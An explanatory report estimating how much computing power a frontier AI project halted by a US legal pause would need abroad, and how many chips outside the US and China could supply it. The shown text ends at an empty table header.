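# Computing capacity as the limit on moving halted frontier AI work abroad

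## What would have to move, and why computing power may decide it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A handful of companies, mostly American, build them by running very large numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months. Some US politicians and campaigners now want the law to stop that work, at least for a while. Anyone weighing such a law has to estimate how much of the work would continue abroad.

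Suppose Congress halts the training of any model more capable than those that already exist. Most employees of the leading labs wait or find other jobs. Three hundred researchers want to continue, and a foreign government offers them visas, offices and money. They know how to build the next model, but the chips they used to build the last one are in American data centers, under American law, and they cannot take them abroad. Whether they can continue depends largely on what computing power they find there for their experiments.

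A pause is a legally binding halt or cap on frontier AI development in one or more jurisdictions. A company's own decision to stop does not count, because the company can reverse it. OpenAI, for example, stopped training its most capable models in 2026 and said it would resume once it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

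Binding limits are under discussion too. On September 3, 2026, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process running. Its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes prison terms of up to 20 years, as well as export controls and international agreements to stop superintelligence in other countries. On November 12, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on a California unfair competition law, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze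 new models*. An order against these five companies could leave a sixth free to continue without leaving the state. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The essay also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal would amount to a pause only if a government turned the limits into law.

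### Four ways to move the work

The three hundred researchers could move abroad and take their knowledge of how to train a model with them. Settling them in new offices might take only a few months. But they would arrive without chips, so someone would have to supply their computing power.

Their employer could re-register abroad, so that a foreign parent company owns the business, its contracts and its models. That changes which country's company law applies, but the data centers stay where they are, so a company that moves only its registration still has nothing to train on outside the pause. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could block even this kind of departure with export controls it already has.

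A third possibility is to ship the chips. Someone has to take the servers out of their racks, obtain a license under the Export Administration Regulations (the US rules on exporting listed goods, including advanced AI chips), and install the machines in a building with enough electricity and cooling, which a warehouse lacks.

Alternatively, only the computing jobs could move, without any people, companies or hardware crossing a border. Researchers in San Francisco would send code and data over a network to a data center in a country without a pause, and get the trained model back the same way. This is remote access, which means using chips without possessing them. Congress could forbid residents to do it wherever the chips are, but inspectors would have to find rental contracts and network connections, which are much harder to spot than a building full of servers.

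A serious attempt would probably mix these. A core team might settle in one country, set up a company there and rent machines in another. Every version needs many working chips that the pause does not reach, and an owner who lets the team use them. Staff and company papers can cross a border in weeks or months, but a large computing site takes much longer to build from nothing. This is the basic reason to think that computing power, more than people, sets the limit.

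### Leakage

Leakage is the part of the halted work that continues in places the pause does not cover. The idea comes from climate policy. If one country taxes carbon emissions and its neighbor does not, a steelmaker may close a furnace in the first and expand one in the second. Economists call this carbon leakage and express it as a ratio: the rise in emissions abroad that the policy causes, divided by the fall at home. The same ratio works for a pause:

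leakage rate = halted work that restarts elsewhere ÷ all the work halted

If a pause stops 100 projects and 20 of them resume abroad, the rate is 20 percent. A Chinese lab that trains a model it would have trained anyway does not raise the rate. Its progress may still matter a great deal to whether a pause is wise, because it can catch up while American labs are paused. But that drawback comes from the pause itself, and blocking relocation would not remove it.

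AI projects differ from carbon emissions in having something closer to a minimum size. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, and every further ton adds to the harm. But an AI team with a tenth of its former computing power might produce a model somewhat behind the frontier, or no frontier work at all. The number of researchers who leave, or even of chips they obtain, is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the halted work survives.

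### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. The word can mean the stock of chips installed in some place or the number of operations those chips perform. Operations are counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which means operations per second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOPS.

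*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the computation OpenAI used for training as about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 (2019) and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023), or 10,000 times as much. The paper gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny when it was written.

To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A newer chip with twice that speed counts as two H100e. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of their peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, while about 32,000 H100s would finish it in 90 days.

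H100-equivalents don't account for how quickly chips can fetch numbers from memory or exchange results with each other. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that either can hold a cluster well below its theoretical speed. Ten thousand H100e connected by fast links in one hall can train a model that would be hard to train on the same number spread over twenty sites.

Electricity use is the other common measure, and it helps outsiders find a large site. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 32,000 chips in the example need about 22 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Belfield describes a much larger site, for a possible 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on tens of millions of H100e, with a power supply of 5 gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people. (Ten million actual H100s would need 7 gigawatts for the chips alone, so the projection relies on more efficient chips.)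 That projection dates from 2024 and assumed that developers would keep scaling up. A relocated project might aim far lower.

AI companies use compute for experiments, final training runs and serving users. Experiments are trial runs, most of them much smaller than the final run, in which researchers test a new method or mix of data and discard what fails. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Serving users means running the finished model to answer their requests, which takes more compute as the number of customers grows. A relocated project could give up customers and the revenue they bring, but it would still need experiments to find out what works.

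The uses also differ in how easily a government can see or stop them. A team can divide its experiments among several data centers owned by different companies, while a final run usually needs many thousands of closely linked chips in one place for weeks. If lawmakers write a pause as a cap on the FLOP in any single run, they restrict the final run but may leave most of the experiments legal. A fixed cap also weakens over time, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given capability with less compute, lets developers do more below the cap each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly.

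### Whether the work would follow the people

The argument that halted work would move abroad dates back at least to September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a week of debate on an AI pause. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, contrasted an ideal pause, a treaty among all governments able to develop powerful AI, with the likely one, which would cover some Western countries and leave hardware research alone. Under the likely pause, Belrose expected illegal labs inside those countries to train on rented machines outside them, and the least cautious researchers to join foreign labs, often remotely. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment while they had the chance. Enforcement would also get harder, because the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, or 16-fold in a decade.

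Later that year, Christiano (2023) was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, writing that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without one on new hardware, would have "more ambiguous" effects on catastrophic risk. The two main costs he named were that development would shift to laxer jurisdictions and that it would catch up faster later, when more hardware was available. Only the first is leakage, because the catch-up could happen entirely at home after the pause ends.

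Legal scholarship gives some support to the idea that other jurisdictions would welcome companies that move. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between jurisdictions, treats companies and regulators as players in a game whose outcomes include compliance, successful evasion and exit. Companies can share the gains from moving with the place that receives them, which gives that place a reason to keep its rules loose. Fear of the same result shapes what industry leaders will support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also stop, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he favored trying to slow down if other countries did.

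Belrose's forecast is weak evidence of large leakage. It assumes that progress outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace", so the pause would have some effect, and Belrose doesn't estimate how many chips the foreign hosts would have. Some of the predictions also fit badly together. Belrose expects that a country with strong domestic support for its pause might be tempted to go to war over foreign AI research. A government that alarmed would surely try trade pressure and chip controls first, and then hardware would not flow freely to the places researchers went. Still, leakage is possible even if the United States is already among the laxest places for technology companies, because once it pauses, any country that does not will be laxer.

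The opposing view is that access to hardware limits where the work can move. Belfield argues that frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and on chips from a very concentrated supply chain, so a regulator would need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield compares this with nuclear material. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their plan for a global pause on the same premise. It includes a registry of chips, identity checks on those who buy or rent them, and hardware that blocks computing beyond a set amount. If they are right, three hundred researchers could move to any country and still find no one able to give them a frontier cluster.

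The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A concentrated supply chain gives governments much more control over chips that manufacturers have yet to deliver than over chips already running in a foreign data center, which the owner can keep using for years. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their hardware controls are not ready for use, and they do not assume that the political will exists. Belfield lists developments that would weaken the case, including significant algorithmic improvements and advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites.

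Both camps accept that a relocated project needs hardware. They disagree about three things that can be estimated: how much hardware it needs, how much is beyond the pausing government's reach, and how fast that amount can grow.

### The questions to answer, in order

An assessor can save effort by taking the questions in order, because an early answer sometimes makes the rest unnecessary. For example, a project that needs 50,000 H100e for a year could not move to a country that has 5,000 and no prospect of more.

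1. What does the pause forbid, and whom does it bind? A ban on large runs in US data centers leaves a resident free to rent chips abroad. A ban on the conduct of US persons does not.
2. How much compute does the restarted project need, with experiments and the final run counted separately?
3. How many suitable chips already run outside the paused country, and who owns and operates them? An American cloud company may control a data center in Asia or Europe.
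4. Which of those chips, and which future deliveries, could the paused country cut off? The same question applies to the project's money and to its company's legal move.
5. Would the owners of the remaining chips rent enough of them to this customer, close enough together and for long enough?
6. If they would not, how soon could a willing host such as a Gulf state or China supply the capacity?
7. Where the chips are available, can the project assemble enough people who know how to use them?

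## Estimating how much computing a restarted project would need

How many chips a training run needs depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice (its utilization), and the time allowed:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

If the same run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization has to finish in 100 days, each chip has 8.64 million seconds to work. In that time it performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10²¹, useful operations. Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 29,000 chips.

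Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the answer can move:

| Assumption changed | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None (H100s, 40% utilization, 100 days) | 29,000 |
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| One year | 8,000 |
| 20% utilization | 58,000 |
| 10% utilization | 116,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 chips | 11,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 chips | 44,000 |

A team short of chips can train for longer. With 8,000 H100s it could finish the same run in a year, though by then someone may have found methods that make a much shorter run just as good. Companies with plenty of chips also accept runs of several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

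The assumption of 40 percent utilization is the one most likely to be too generous, and a team that has just moved to unfamiliar machines should not count on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that two Chinese companies reached 15 to 35 percent during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Those companies used H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and links. For reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, the paper assumes 5 to 20 percent, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Poor management can lower utilization just as much. *AI*, Parekh's newsletter post about Anthropic's shortage of chips, repeats a report that the Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee ran at 11 percent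 while Elon Musk's company xAI trained its own models there. At that rate, its 220,000 chips did the work of about 60,000 at 40 percent.

Using newer chips reduces both the number needed and the electricity they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one GB200, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, at 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), and a Trainium2 at about two-thirds of one. Including servers and networking, 29,000 H100s draw about 42 megawatts, while the roughly 11,000 GB200s that could replace them draw about 24. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers also roughly doubles the H100's peak speed and could halve the number of chips needed, if the model still trains well at the lower precision.

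The example comes to about 70 million chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting one chip, the run would cost between $105 million and $210 million. A newcomer might pay more, because prices have risen in 2026 and short contracts carry a premium. Even so, the sum is small for this industry, where Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

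### How large a run has to be

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how much compute the newest American models had taken to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, then reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

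So 29,000 H100s for 100 days would be enough, on paper, to train most of the models that one of the leading companies released this year. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a team without Anthropic's methods would need more. The estimate also may not cover the largest models, which may be the ones that matter. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable line, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 87,000 H100s for 100 days.

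Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can matter this much even when training runs are small, because most of a research program's compute goes into finding out what the final run should look like. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

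### The research program around the run

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that the data centers it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, worked out how many of each type the added power could run, and summed their speeds. It also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million, so the first figure is probably about right.

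The 29,000 chips in the example are less than 2 percent of that fleet. The share is probably smaller now, because in May Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI's capacity would grow about fourfold again during 2026.

The fullest breakdown of what the other fifty-nine chips do is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users, and estimated the cost of the final runs separately. Those runs took about 7 percent of the total, serving users took roughly a quarter, and the remaining two-thirds went on experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

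More recent figures separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, but they do not show how much went to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and half to serving users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic's figures are the best recent evidence because they come from a filing with the US securities regulator. Better data may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute.

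To split the research part further, an assessor has to borrow ratios from other companies and years. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They got 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing their shares. If final runs also take between a tenth and a quarter of Anthropic's research compute, they account for roughly 7 to 15 percent of all its compute, and experiments and other research account for more than half.

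Dividing the chip count for one run by these ratios gives the count for a whole project. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s working for a year. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so a share of spending is roughly a share of chip time. If the final run is 22.6 percent of the program, as at MiniMax, the whole program needs about 35,000 H100s for a year. At OpenAI's 9.6 percent, it needs about 83,000. The range is based on estimates for three companies, each with wide error bars, and part of MiniMax's high ratio comes from a video model whose training cost is uncertain. The range is still a better starting point than 29,000 chips for 100 days, which assumes that the team gets everything right the first time.

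The team can skip the experiments only if it already knows the results. Some of the people who move will know many of them. Whether they could find new methods with few chips is a separate question about how far skill can replace compute.

### What the project is trying to do

A relocated team might want to match today's models, keep improving on them, or lead the field. These aims require such different amounts of compute that an estimate means little until the assessor has chosen one.

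Matching today's models takes the least compute, because the team knows that its goal is reachable and can learn from those who reached it. Denain and Wu list the ways to learn: publications, rumors, studying how a finished model behaves, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Learning from others can save a lot of compute. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, those sums would rent about 8,000 and 12,000 H100s for a year. Neither company was at the frontier, so their budgets reflect the compute needed to follow it rather than catch up with it. For a team that wants to reproduce a 10²⁶ FLOP model from scratch, the range of 35,000 to 83,000 H100s for a year seems more realistic,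 though veterans of a leading lab might need fewer.

A team that wants to keep improving its models has no such target to copy. It must try ideas that may fail, at a scale large enough to show whether they would work in a bigger run. There is no clear minimum for this. Epoch AI points out that companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute, so a smaller fleet would slow progress rather than stop it. At the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e for all purposes, including serving customers, and OpenAI had about 386,000. Both were advancing the frontier at the time, which suggests that a relocated project without customers might make real progress with roughly 100,000 to 200,000 H100e. But both companies have since grown several times over, and they may have already tried the ideas that a team could test with a 2024 fleet.

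How much computing a project needs to lead the field depends on who else is still working. If a pause stops every other leading developer, the project needs only enough to improve on today's models. If strong competitors remain outside the pause, it has to keep up with them, which has recently been expensive. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent in one quarter would rent between 1.5 and 2.3 million H100s for that quarter. Single training runs are growing too. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would occupy about 430,000 H100s, or 170,000 GB200s, for 100 days, not counting experiments.

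A project that aims to lead therefore needs millions of chips, rather than the tens of thousands needed to match. The claim that frontier work "could simply move abroad" may be plausible only if the goal is to match.

### What the project starts with

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain nearly everything the model has learned. A team with a good set of weights can skip the training run that produced them. How much compute this saves again depends on the aim.

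A team that starts from nothing needs enough computing for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments for both. It also has to collect and clean its own data, which mainly takes time rather than chips.

A team can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and that the average gap in test scores is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The team would start slightly behind the frontier and use its chips for further training.

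Reinforcement learning can improve an existing model a lot. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from data that Kaplan published. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3, a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite better pretraining. The testing conditions were not identical, so small differences mean little, but the twelve-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is not small on that scale.

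The compute for this stage is harder to estimate. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed it was between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the base model. For a base model of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10 percent utilization, the team would need between 1,200 and 35,000 H100s for 100 days. Developers have probably put more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024, so the upper half of the range is the safer guess. The low utilization also offsets part of the saving in compute, and at the top of the range, further training alone would occupy more chips than the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the first example.

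The third possibility is that someone takes the weights of a leading closed model abroad. Whether US law would allow this depends on export controls. A project with those weights would match today's models on the day it opened, without any training. It would need chips only to run the model, which it could also use as a research assistant or to generate training data, as any lab does with its own best model.

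Neither kind of weights would help a project much in leading the field. They would save it one or more final training runs, perhaps a tenth to a quarter of research compute, but it would still have to run the experiments that would produce the next model. Weights are therefore important in assessing the risk that a copy of today's models appears abroad, while the size of the computing fleet matters more in assessing the risk of a new frontier lab.

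### How better methods lower the count

All these numbers are for the end of 2026, and algorithmic progress will shrink them as developers find better model designs, data and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test.

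If that rate holds, a model that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days today will need about 4,800 a year from now and 800 in two years. A company could fit 800 H100s in an ordinary commercial data center. A limit on chips therefore only delays a project that aims to match the models of 2026. Anthropic's figures alarmed backslashN because plans for an international agreement often assume that governments can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, and the number of such clusters grows as the necessary size falls.

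Nesov's reply suggests that the largest models are not yet so easy to build. He guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. If so, a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP with the latest methods, and a better one would take more. A threefold gain is half what Ho and colleagues would predict for a full year, though both numbers are uncertain enough to be compatible.

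A project that wants to lead gains less from algorithmic progress than one that wants to match existing capabilities, because its competitors also use better methods and have tended to use the computing they save to run larger or more experiments. The sixfold rate is also an average over past models. It does not mean that experiments need only a sixth as much computing, because researchers still have to test new ideas at a scale close to that of the runs they are planning.

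The rate of progress might well fall during a pause. Most of the progress has come from the companies that a pause would stop, and they made it with fleets of hundreds of thousands of chips or more. If those fleets stop running experiments, fewer ideas will be tested. Followers also now learn from each new frontier model. A relocated team could still study the models of 2026, but it would have no newer ones to learn from.

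Other factors could keep the rate of progress up. If the cap applied only to run size, the paused companies could keep experimenting and would have a strong reason to look for methods that get better results from runs under the cap. AI systems also now do part of the research. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger, IT之家 reports. A relocated team could use the same systems if it had access to them.

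Nobody has observed a pause, so the rate of progress during one is a guess. If progress slowed from sixfold to twofold a year, the example run would need about 7,200 H100s after two years instead of 800. An assessor should work out both cases and be wary of any conclusion that holds in only one.

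## Counting the chips outside the paused country, and finding who controls them

A relocated team has to find its chips in a country the pause does not cover. Several million H100e are already outside the United States and China, far more than the team would need to match today's best models or to keep improving on them. It is harder to find enough of them in one place, with an owner that is beyond the reach of US law and has no customer it would rather serve.

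### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and the remaining 18 percent in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That page summarizes an estimate that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz published in October 2026. The American share seems to be rising. 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, puts it at 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. The report is a little careless, since it calls Epoch AI both independent and part of the University of Washington, but its other shares match Epoch AI's summary, so the 78 percent is probably right too.

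According to the same report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips. If those chips supply 10 percent of the world's computing power, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Chip counts can therefore badly mislead an assessor, so H100e are the safer unit.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Applying the shares to that total gives about 14.4 million in the United States, 2 million in China and 3.6 million everywhere else. The 3.6 million is about twice OpenAI's fleet at the time. If the United States pauses alone, China's 2 million brings the total outside the pause to 5.6 million.

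Set against the 3.6 million, the needs of a relocated project look like this:

| Aim | H100e needed | Share of the 3.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Match today's models | 35,000–83,000 | 1–2% |
| Keep improving on them | 100,000–200,000 | 3–6% |
| Lead against strong competitors | 1.5–2.3 million | 42–64% |

The last row is based on the number of chips that Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would rent. A project on that scale would need about half the AI chips outside the two largest countries, more than any host could plausibly gather. The other two aims need only a small part of the total, so the total supply of chips does not rule them out.

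The 3.6 million includes chips that had been delivered but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Those totals imply that between 2.2 and 2.9 million H100e were running outside the United States and China.

The stock has also grown a great deal since then. The computing power sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Starting from sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, that rate would bring the cumulative total to about 31 million by the middle of 2026 and 39 million by the end of September. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google. Even if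 the United States took 78 percent of the computing power sold in those nine months, other countries, including China, gained about 4 million H100e. The foreign stock can therefore grow fast even as its share of the total falls, and a relocated project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the total. The best data on owners and users stop at the end of 2025, however, so they should be used with the older total.

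### Customs records and their gaps

The October estimate comes mainly from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, mounting the finished silicon and its memory together in a working unit. Almost every chip then has to cross a border to reach its buyer, and customs offices on both sides record the type of goods, their value and the other country. In principle, an analyst can estimate a country's stock by adding up its imports and subtracting what it ships onward. Chips that China makes for itself may never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production.

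The customs categories are much broader than AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, uses one code for processors and controllers and another for servers, and calls the first a proxy for AI chips. Imports under the first code were $304 billion in 2023, a total that includes processors for laptops, cars and household appliances. The top five importing countries took 60.5 percent. If the United States alone holds 72 percent of AI compute, the raw trade figures are a poor measure of AI compute, and any estimate depends on how well the analyst separates AI chips from the rest.

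Some shipments also appear in the records of only one country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would count about $3 billion of servers as still in Malaysia when they had probably gone to China. This would raise the 18 percent share elsewhere and lower China's 10 percent. The effect on the totals may be small, since the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that 660,000 H100e of chips were smuggled to China through 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100e, which equals 10 percent of 20 million.

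Even an accurate import record shows only the importer and the country, not who will use the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, reportedly more than any other importer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

### Lists of clusters and satellite surveys

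An older method adds up the performance of individual machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) listed individual AI supercomputers, which are large groups of linked AI chips, and totaled their performance by country. The United States had 75 percent of the total and China had 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

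A list of this kind can give the size of each system, which customs records cannot, but it can include only systems that someone has disclosed or discovered. According to *Epoch AI*, a short technology briefing by Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI states in its documentation that its data cover 10 to 20 percent of the performance of the world's GPU clusters. Coverage is worst where owners are secretive. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

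The two methods nearly agree on the United States, at 72 and 75 percent. Because they have different weaknesses, a share of about three-quarters is fairly safe. Undeclared re-exports can distort the customs estimate, while the list probably favors American companies that announce their projects. The methods disagree much more about countries other than the United States and China, whose combined share is 18 percent in the customs estimate and 10 percent in the list. Out of a total of 20 million H100e, those shares are 3.6 million and 2 million. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the list is older. But a list of large, known systems would also miss chips spread across many small data centers. If this explains most of the gap, much of the compute abroad is in places too small for a big training run.

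More recently, Epoch AI has surveyed data centers using satellite images and building permits, which reveal a site even if its owner does not disclose it. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 the survey covered more than 60 sites, operating or under construction, with about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 were in China. By September the survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which left more than half outside the survey.

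### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

National shares show only where the chips are located. The chips' owner and user may each come from a different country. At Sines in Portugal, for example, the British company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. At Lake Mariner in New York State, one of the users is G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. A Portuguese regulator could send inspectors to Sines, but Nscale decides whom to rent to, and Microsoft can use the chips until its contract ends. A relocated project needs consent from an owner and a host government, and the current user has to leave or make room.

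Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent from cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly use their own.

Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon that buyers acquired from 2022 onward. It converts them to H100 equivalents by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so chips that are weak at 8 bits count for less than they would if compared by 16-bit training speed.

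The 71 percent looks almost the same as the 72 percent of compute that is in the United States, but they are different sets of chips. American companies own many machines abroad, and other companies own many machines in America. An assessor would like to know how much of the 3.6 million H100e outside the United States and China belongs to the hyperscalers. The world totals give only very wide limits:

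1. Companies other than the five hyperscalers owned 29 percent of 20 million, or 5.8 million H100e.
2. About 2 million of these were in China, if the hyperscalers owned almost nothing there.
3. Another 550,000 were in Tennessee, at the two Colossus data centers that xAI built.
4. That leaves about 3.2 million, which includes the chips of smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

The hyperscalers could own anywhere from about a tenth of the compute outside the United States and China, if nearly all of those 3.2 million were abroad, to almost all of it, if nearly all were in the United States. Only data on individual sites can narrow that range. The share matters because hyperscalers have their headquarters, managers and most of their property in the United States, so Congress can order them not to rent to a relocated project, even if the chips are in Asia. Congress would have a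 harder time commanding Nscale or a state-owned company in another country.

### The largest sites abroad

By the standards of the American sites, there are few large AI data centers outside the United States and China. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of what each site had in operation in early June 2026:

| Site | Country | H100e | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
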